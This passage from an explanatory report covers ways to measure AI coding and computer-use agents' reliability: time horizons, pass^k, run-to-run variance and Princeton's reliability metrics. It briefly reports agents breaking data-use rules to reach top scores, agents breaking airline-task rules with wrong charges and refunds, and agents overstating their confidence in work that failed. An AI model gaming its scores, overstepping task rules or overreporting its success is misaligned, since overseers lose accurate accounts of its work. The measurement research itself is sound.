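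Real agents can do better than this arithmetic implies because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs from two models by cause. Repeating an unsuccessful action accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by the later o1. They credit much of the growth in horizons to this ability to recover. But an agent can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice, such as the rounding fault.

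### Objections to the time horizon

The most practical objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and their instructions state what counts as success. METR agrees. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The trend may therefore hold for messier work, even though the measured time horizon overstates the length of the messy tasks that agents can complete.

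Task length also depends on who is timed. When METR used changes from its own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If a payments engineer expects to finish an upgrade in an hour, the illustrative curve gives a success rate of 94%, but the rate falls to between 81% and 59% if the same upgrade would take a newcomer 5 to 18 hours. METR recommends thinking of task length as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

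Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work to compare 80% horizons on real tasks with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam finds that the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the real-work horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

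Naam estimated the METR figures for these models from their scores on a broader index of benchmarks, not from direct METR measurements, so any error in that conversion affects the ratio. Employees may also have given the agents some impossible tasks, a criticism that Naam discusses. Still, even the 5.4 hours in the illustrative table is 20 times as long as 16 minutes, and a moderate error in the conversion would not close that gap. A team would be unwise to use a published horizon for its own repository without testing the agent there.

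The second difficulty is that there are few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements with that suite were unreliable above 16 hours. The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are estimates too.

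Better measurements of how long tasks take humans would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks has a large effect on the measured horizon. When METR moved to the larger suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. In March, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks. METR suspects that the model was simply good at the research-engineering tasks among them, and considers the result an example of how much a few tasks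 can matter.

The statistical model adds further uncertainty. The logistic curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks, which make its slope shallower. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's choice of curve may therefore somewhat understate the length of tasks that models can complete reliably.

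Errors in the human times could move the results either way. METR roughly estimates that correcting for noise in task lengths would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR also argues that the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, and that most reasonable changes leave an estimate inside its already wide confidence interval.

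The same proportional increase in the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The illustrative 99% horizon of eight minutes falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where a tiny change in the success rate would move the horizon a long way. An engineer should not treat it as a limit below which tasks are safe to delegate.

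### Reading the horizon as hours of autonomy

METR's chart of time horizons has spread far beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting it and suggesting that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. Such posts can easily mislead readers into thinking that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can safely work alone for 27 hours.

The hours in METR's time horizons describe how long a task would take a person, and METR explicitly rejects reading them as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might finish a 27-hour task in one night, or make no progress all night on a task that a person could do in an hour. Agents also fail half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon, so no payments company would accept their work on such tasks without review.

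A team also cannot add up small tasks to fill the hours. METR would count ten separate two-hour upgrades as a two-hour task done ten times, not as a 20-hour task. On the illustrative curve, each upgrade has a 90% chance of success, so on average one upgrade a night fails. If the failures are independent, all ten succeed on only 35% of nights.

The horizon also doesn't measure how severe a failure is. An upgrade that stops the service from starting and one that quietly overcharges every customer would each count as one failed run.

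## Success on every attempt at the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. A company can find this out only by running the agent several times on each task.

### Three rates from the same runs

pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Engineers can estimate all three from the same records. They run the agent *n* times on a task and count the successes, *c*. For that task, pass@1 is *c*/*n*, and the other two are

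pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only failures, while the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. Averaging over tasks gives the figure for the whole benchmark.

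Suppose the payments agent attempts one upgrade ten times and succeeds eight times. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. The shortcut of cubing the observed rate of 0.8 gives 51%. This shortcut is too high on average because the observed rate is only an estimate, and cubing magnifies errors above the true rate more than errors below it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, is consistently too low.

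The bias can be several percentage points when *k* is close to *n*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and estimated pass^20 from the observed rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.4% by this method but succeeded in all 20 runs on only 102 tasks, or 20.1%.

### When retries help

*τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark that proposed pass^k, recommends pass@k for tasks such as code generation, where unit tests can identify a good attempt, and pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer. An agent that merges its own code overnight is closer to the customer service case. Its attempts may also have effects that nobody can undo. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of calls to online services, notes that an agent whose calls have side effects "does not get free retries". If the payments upgrade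 converts the live database to a new format, discarding the patch does not restore the old format.

When a team can discard attempts, the value of retrying depends on how accurately the grader chooses among them. The tests in the earlier example pass 95% of correct upgrades and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose half of the upgrades are easy, with a true success rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a rate of 20%. If the agent tries each upgrade once, 13% of the accepted upgrades are wrong. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, every upgrade is accepted and 23% are wrong. Most of the additional accepted upgrades are hard ones, for which the tests pass nearly as many wrong attempts as correct ones.

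*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much retries help on a real task. Agents improved a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the researchers scored each program on a million flights the agents had never seen. Ten of the 312 runs produced programs that broke the rules about which data they could use, and these included the seven highest scores. Choosing the best attempt by score alone would therefore have favoured programs that broke the rules. After the researchers rejected those runs, the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single attempt, by about three-quarters of the normal variation between runs.

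### Why an average cannot be raised to the power *k*

To get pass^k for a benchmark, an evaluator raises each task's success probability to the power *k* and then averages. Averaging first gives a different and usually much lower number. Two imaginary agents with the same pass@1 show how far apart the results can be:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
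| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a good grader and five tries at each task, a team would do far better with the agent that has a 50% chance on every task. For unsupervised work, it should prefer the agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, provided it can work out which half that is.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR ran each task six times, so GPT-5's pass^6 was about 33%. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have been less than 2%.

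Agents with the same average pass rate can also differ in consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both passed 44% of single attempts, but their pass^8 scores, which measure success on all eight attempts at a task, were 18% and 13%. GLM-5.2 passed 29% of single attempts but had a higher pass^8 score than GPT-6 Astra, at 16%.

Model rankings reverse in a similar way on programming problems. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 recent problems, five times each. The models had to solve each problem in a single reply, without tools. With the more detailed of two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 53.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 52.8%. But Claude solved 43% of the problems all five times, while Gemini solved only 36%.

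A published average doesn't show how often a model succeeds on every attempt at the same task. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of attempts, but its leaderboard gives no results for individual tasks, so the model's pass^5 could be anything from 4% to 52%.

### One benchmark, ten times over

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study from KTH, a university in Stockholm, tested three models on all 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task ten times in every combination of two harnesses and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word. The researchers compared the settings that the models' developers suggest with a temperature of zero, at which a model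 should always pick the most likely token.

Within each of the twelve configurations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single run of Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness might have given a success rate anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points, but comparing single runs of two identical agents could produce a gap of that size.

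A temperature of zero did not make the results repeatable, partly because of how model servers do their arithmetic. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 points at the suggested settings, and it did not fall for any pairing of model and harness. Lowering the temperature to zero also reduced the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Devstral-2, the largest of the three models, scored about the same at both settings.

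Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In the simpler harness, pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at the suggested temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django. One run then searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole folder and made the change correctly. The example shows how a small difference can grow into a failure, but not how often this happens. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge early, including pairs that end with the same result.

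In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Raising 34.4% to the fifth power gives only 0.5%, so the agent was far more consistent than its average suggests. Even so, more than half of its successes came on tasks it could not reliably solve five times in a row.

### Repeated runs of newer models

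The KTH models have openly available weights and were well behind the best commercial models. Two studies from November 2026 tested much newer agents. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark, and counted how often each model earned full credit. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 242 tasks from recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, and ran 12 pairings of model and harness three times on each. The table compares some of their results with KTH's.

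| Study | Agent | *k* | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | Kimi K3 in Codex | 3 | 39.3% | 57.3% | 23.8% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |

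The three studies used different tasks, so only agents from the same study are directly comparable. In the last study, Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, so a team that can check several attempts would choose it. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks every time, which would make it the choice for a team that merges the first attempt. The figures for Opus 5.5 are probably slightly too high, because Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated 27 of its runs that hit a limit on steps or output. Someone who leaves the agent running overnight would count those runs as failures.

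Across Lu and colleagues' 12 pairings, agents solved 16.2% of tasks in all three runs, failed 60.9% in all three, and had mixed results on 22.8%. In 58% of the cases where a pairing solved a task at least once, it also failed that task at least once.

Frontier models can be much more consistent on other kinds of work. On the 467 tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, the strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower on pass^5 than on pass@1, while the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points lower. But a high pass@k doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 of 96.5% on 17 engineering simulations and a pass^3 of only 77.1%.

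Some of the inconsistency comes from graders. If tests reject 5% of correct work at random, a perfect agent has a pass^5 of 77%. If they reject all correct work on the same 5% of tasks, its pass^5 is 95%. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests they had already revised, and used another model to judge which patches were correct. The revised tests still rejected 34% of the correct patches from one model and 49% from another. The tests for these tasks were unusually troublesome, but the result suggests that agents solved some of the "never" and "mixed" tasks more often than the scores show.

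### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the payments company wants to know whether a new agent is better than its current one. The number of runs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect and on how much the scores vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of complete passes through the benchmark that each agent needs:

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)².

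Here *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the true difference. The 2.8 comes from accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and requiring an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's statistical power). With the typical KTH standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 passes and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. On a 500-task benchmark, 36 passes are 18,000 attempts per agent. Jarmak recommends choosing beforehand the smallest difference that would change the team's decision, to avoid running more passes than it needs.

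Running the same tasks more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance differences between runs, and the choice of tasks often adds more. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, chance differences between runs added 0.4 to 1.9 points of uncertainty to each score, while the choice of tasks added 3.3 to 5.5 points. After a few runs, a team would therefore learn more from new tasks than from repeating the old ones.

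An agent's total score can also be steady even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score of the seven models, but its results on any one task varied the most, and the differences cancelled out. The total can also be steady because the agent consistently passes or fails most tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a small agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each and had mixed results on only 35. The variance of its total score was about a third of what it would have been if every attempt had had the same chance of success.

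When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can get more from the results by comparing them task by task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. For results that are simply pass or fail, the standard method is McNemar's test, which ignores every task on which the agents agree. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only one agent solved and *c* the number that only the other solved. The difference is convincing at the usual 5% level if

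|*b* − *c*| is at least about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*).

Suppose a company's old agent and a new one each attempt the same 200 past upgrades once. Both succeed on 150, both fail on 20, only the new agent succeeds on 20, and only the old one succeeds on 10. The new agent's success rate is 85% and the old one's is 80%. The difference of 10 upgrades is below the threshold of 1.96 × √30, or about 10.7, so the company can't yet conclude that the new agent is better.

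Public rankings often fail this test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so they differed only on the other 164. In a typical neighbouring pair, the agents had different results on 61 tasks. One agent would have needed to solve about 15 more tasks than the other for the test to separate them, but the median lead was one. The test can't prove that two agents are equally good, and most of these entries may well differ slightly.

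A comparison of two agents is valid only if both receive exactly the same task. Jarmak describes a planned experiment in which one agent was to work on the original repository and the other on an altered copy. The tasks had the same names, but a difference in results could have come from the altered code.

Ranking agents on a single task takes many more runs than most teams would attempt. In the flight-delay study, comparisons based on three runs ranked the weaker combination of agent and model higher 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliable rankings would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

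### How much a clean record proves

For unsupervised work, the company also needs to know how often its chosen agent might fail. Suppose the agent has succeeded on all *n* attempts. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

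| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Passing all five runs of a task therefore proves very little, even about that task. An agent that has just upgraded the library correctly five times could still have a nearly one-in-two chance of failing the sixth time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures, or about 475 with one failure. Showing that an agent meets the 99.9% to 99.999% success rate that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest for high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs with no failures.

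At one upgrade a month, the payments company would need 25 years to collect 300 results from live work, so it has to use test tasks. It might run the agent ten times on each of 30 past upgrades. But repeated runs of the same upgrade are not independent evidence about future upgrades. If the agent always succeeds on some kinds of upgrade and always fails on others, the nine extra runs of each task add nothing, and 300 successes only show that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Running the agent once on each of 300 different upgrades would support the 1% bound.

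The bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble the work to come. Jarmak writes that "more runs can narrow uncertainty around the wrong population". Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra in the OpenCode harness, and it passed 25.2% of attempts on tasks from public projects and 15.5% on tasks from one company's internal code. Work can also change over time. In the flight-delay study, agents tuned programs on flights from 2005 and 2006, and the programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from 2007.

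A payments company that tests its agent on past upgrades assumes that the next library version will cause the same kinds of trouble as the last few, and that the instructions will be worded similarly. It also trusts the grader, which could miss the rounding fault in all 300 runs.

Finally, the record applies only to the model and harness that produced it. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a company that switched models would have recorded two or three monthly upgrades before it had to start counting again.

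## Success under changed conditions, and warning of failure

Repeating a task under identical conditions shows how much an agent's behavior varies on its own, but the payments agent will rarely work under identical conditions. Next month another engineer may word the instruction differently, or the server that supplies the library may time out during the night. The team also wants to know which upgrades have probably gone wrong, so that a person can check them. The reliability framework of Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University is the fullest attempt so far to measure each of these separately from the average success rate.

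### Four dimensions and their formulas

The framework sorts its twelve metrics into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which are standard concerns in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way every time. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

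averaged over all tasks. An agent that completes the upgrade in five runs out of five scores 1. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Other consistency metrics compare the mix of actions in each run, their order, and what the runs cost.

Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when something around it changes:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / success rate under normal conditions,

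with any result above 1 counted as 1. The framework has separate ratios for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. If the payments agent completes 90% of upgrades as first instructed and 72% when someone rewords the instruction, its prompt robustness is 0.8.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence is a useful guide to its success. After each run, the researchers ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct, from 0 to 100. They group runs with similar answers and compare the average confidence in each group with the group's success rate:

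calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of runs in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|.

If the payments agent reports 90% confidence after every upgrade and 70% of them succeed, its calibration is 0.8. It could raise this to 1 by always reporting 70%, but the engineer would still not know which upgrades to check. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent that always reports 70% gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

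Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm this could do. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Where there is one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations).

An agent working on payments code might complete an upgrade correctly but copy real customer records into a test file in the process. The run would count as both a success and a violation.

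Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave safety out because averaging could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### How the researchers changed the conditions

The 15 models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

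For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. The researchers changed the data formats by altering details such as field names and the way times are written. They also injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Most were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and lost connections. GPT-4o then checked the record of each run for broken rules.

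Some of these changed conditions were milder than they sound. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before passing the fault to the agent. With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent sees one in about 2% of them (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Rewording could also make a task easier. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version asks about Paris directly.

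### Results for 15 models

The small overall gain in reliability came mostly from the airline tasks, with hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the airline scores of two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

| Metric | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
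| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

That is a substantial improvement in four months, though it was measured on only 26 tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks.

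In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still covered the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May, so the tracker had no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The agents' outcome consistency, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

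Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but few faults reached them, so this result is less impressive. Rewording caused more trouble. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists prompt robustness scores from 0.66 to 1.00. The most accurate agent answered 79% of the original questions correctly, and its robustness score of 0.88 means it answered only about 70% of the reworded ones correctly. On the airline tasks, rewording lowered most leading models' scores very little. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while a misread web question can send the whole search in the wrong direction. A library upgrade probably falls between the two, since an agent can take many routes but failing tests will lead it to correct some of its mistakes.

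Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57 for discrimination, barely better than guessing, while an agent that answered only 26% of questions scored 0.76. Some of the gain in calibration may come from higher accuracy alone. A model that reports 90% confidence after every task has a calibration of 0.4 if it succeeds 30% of the time and 0.9 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures in either case.

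Newer models also broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which should especially worry a payments company. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of airline tasks, and those violations had an average weight of 0.6, slightly worse than medium. Its safety score is still 0.96 because the formula multiplies the violation rate by the average weight, so a team should look at the two separately.

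### Objections to the framework

An agent can score well on consistency by always failing. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 13% of questions and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as those of the three top-ranked agents. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a success rate of 20.5%, an outcome consistency of 0.76 and a robustness of 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because a team can plan around an agent that always fails on the same tasks. They also want people to report reliability alongside accuracy, not in place of it. That is reasonable for an expert reading the full table, but the overall score contains no accuracy term, so it could mislead someone who compares only overall scores. pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

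Outcome consistency is also noisy when each task is run five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2, because some tasks split four to one or five to nil by luck. Worse, an earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

The overall score depends on how much weight each dimension gets. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects that the paper weights the dimensions equally without explaining how a company should choose its own weights, and that it may count the same quality twice if some metrics rise and fall together. Different weights can change the ranking considerably. GPT-5.5 is sixth overall, but on consistency alone it would rank about eleventh, behind an agent that succeeds on 28% of tasks. Rabanser and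 colleagues reply that teams can reweight or drop dimensions to suit their work. For example, consistency matters for an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline, but a brainstorming tool should give varied answers.

A more basic objection is that separate reliability scores will become redundant as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for an agent that never fails, and they expect agents to keep failing as researchers write harder benchmarks. In their article on the preprint, they note that agents would become fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they doubt that progress will be linear.

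Their own results partly support the objection. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate, and none of the other nine succeeds on more than 62% of tasks. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.92 on it, so that third has almost no room to rise for them. The results for separate metrics are more convincing, especially the poor discrimination that accurate models show on GAIA, because accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

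### Changed conditions in software work

The Princeton team used only one harness for each benchmark and plans to test Claude Code and Codex. Other researchers have measured parts of the same framework on code.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) altered tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without changing their meaning, and ran four models in two harnesses. The average loss was small, from 1.25 percentage points for the simpler harness on Verified to 3.65 points for OpenCode on Pro. These losses correspond to robustness scores of about 0.99 and 0.95 on Princeton's scale. But a small average can include large losses on a few tasks. Claude Opus in the simpler harness lost 6.7 points on Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that loss. No task showed a loss in all eight combinations of model and harness,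 so a team could not make one list of fragile tasks for every agent.

Changes during a run seem to do more damage. *SWE-Shift* (2026) saves the state of a run partway through and continues it twice, once as before and once after an update that affects the task. To pass, the agent has to finish the task, keep the earlier work that is still valid, and not rely on evidence that the update has made out of date. Across 17 coding agents, with models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, runs that succeeded without the update often failed with it. The original tests could miss some of these failures. In the payments repository, if a colleague in another time zone changed the billing code overnight, after the agent had tested it, the earlier pass would not be evidence about the code the agent merges.

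Princeton's paraphrases keep all the information in an instruction, but real requests also leave information out. *RealSWE* (2026) provides a benchmark for studying how the information and style of a request affect coding agents.

### Confidence in finished code

Coding agents have been badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an experiment on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which agents estimated, after each run, the chance that the work was correct. The agents could read the code but not run the tests.

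| Model family | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Gaps this large limit calibration to between 0.45 and 0.66, far below GPT-5.5's 0.89 on airline tasks. The agents were 5.5 times more likely to be confident about a failure than to doubt a success. Before starting work, the Gemini agent put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its predictions could not separate easy tasks from hard ones. Calibration was best when the review after the run was adversarial.

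Faulty tests could explain part of this. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked better calibrated when the broken airline tasks were removed, because a rightly confident agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. OpenAI considers roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks broken. But even if the tests for all of those tasks had rejected correct work, that would account for only about 30 points of gaps that range from 34 to 55 points.

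*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate with all three methods it tried. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. The scores were still useful for ranking tasks by likelihood of success, so a team could correct them using results from past work. By contrast, the most accurate agent on GAIA had moderately calibrated scores that were almost useless for ranking. The payments company would have to check both calibration and ranking on its own past upgrades before using the agent's confidence to decide which upgrades a person reads.

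A confidence score can be computed from a model's internal activity as well as obtained by asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a method that averages this activity over the actions in a run and trains a simple statistical model to predict success from it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service do not normally give, so Rabanser and colleagues relied on self-reported confidence.

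### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

The Princeton metrics measure inconsistency but not its causes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for those causes in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* by changing one thing at a time. Their agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten.

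The researchers suspected ambiguous instructions, unstable plans and randomness. To test ambiguity, they rewrote each instruction to state what the grader would check. In a separate test, they let agents retry up to five times, with or without feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. To test planning, they started from the clarified instructions, wrote a plan based on earlier runs, and refined it once. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model succeeded in all three runs.

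| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries without specific feedback | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clarified instructions and a refined plan | 65% | 66% | 42% |

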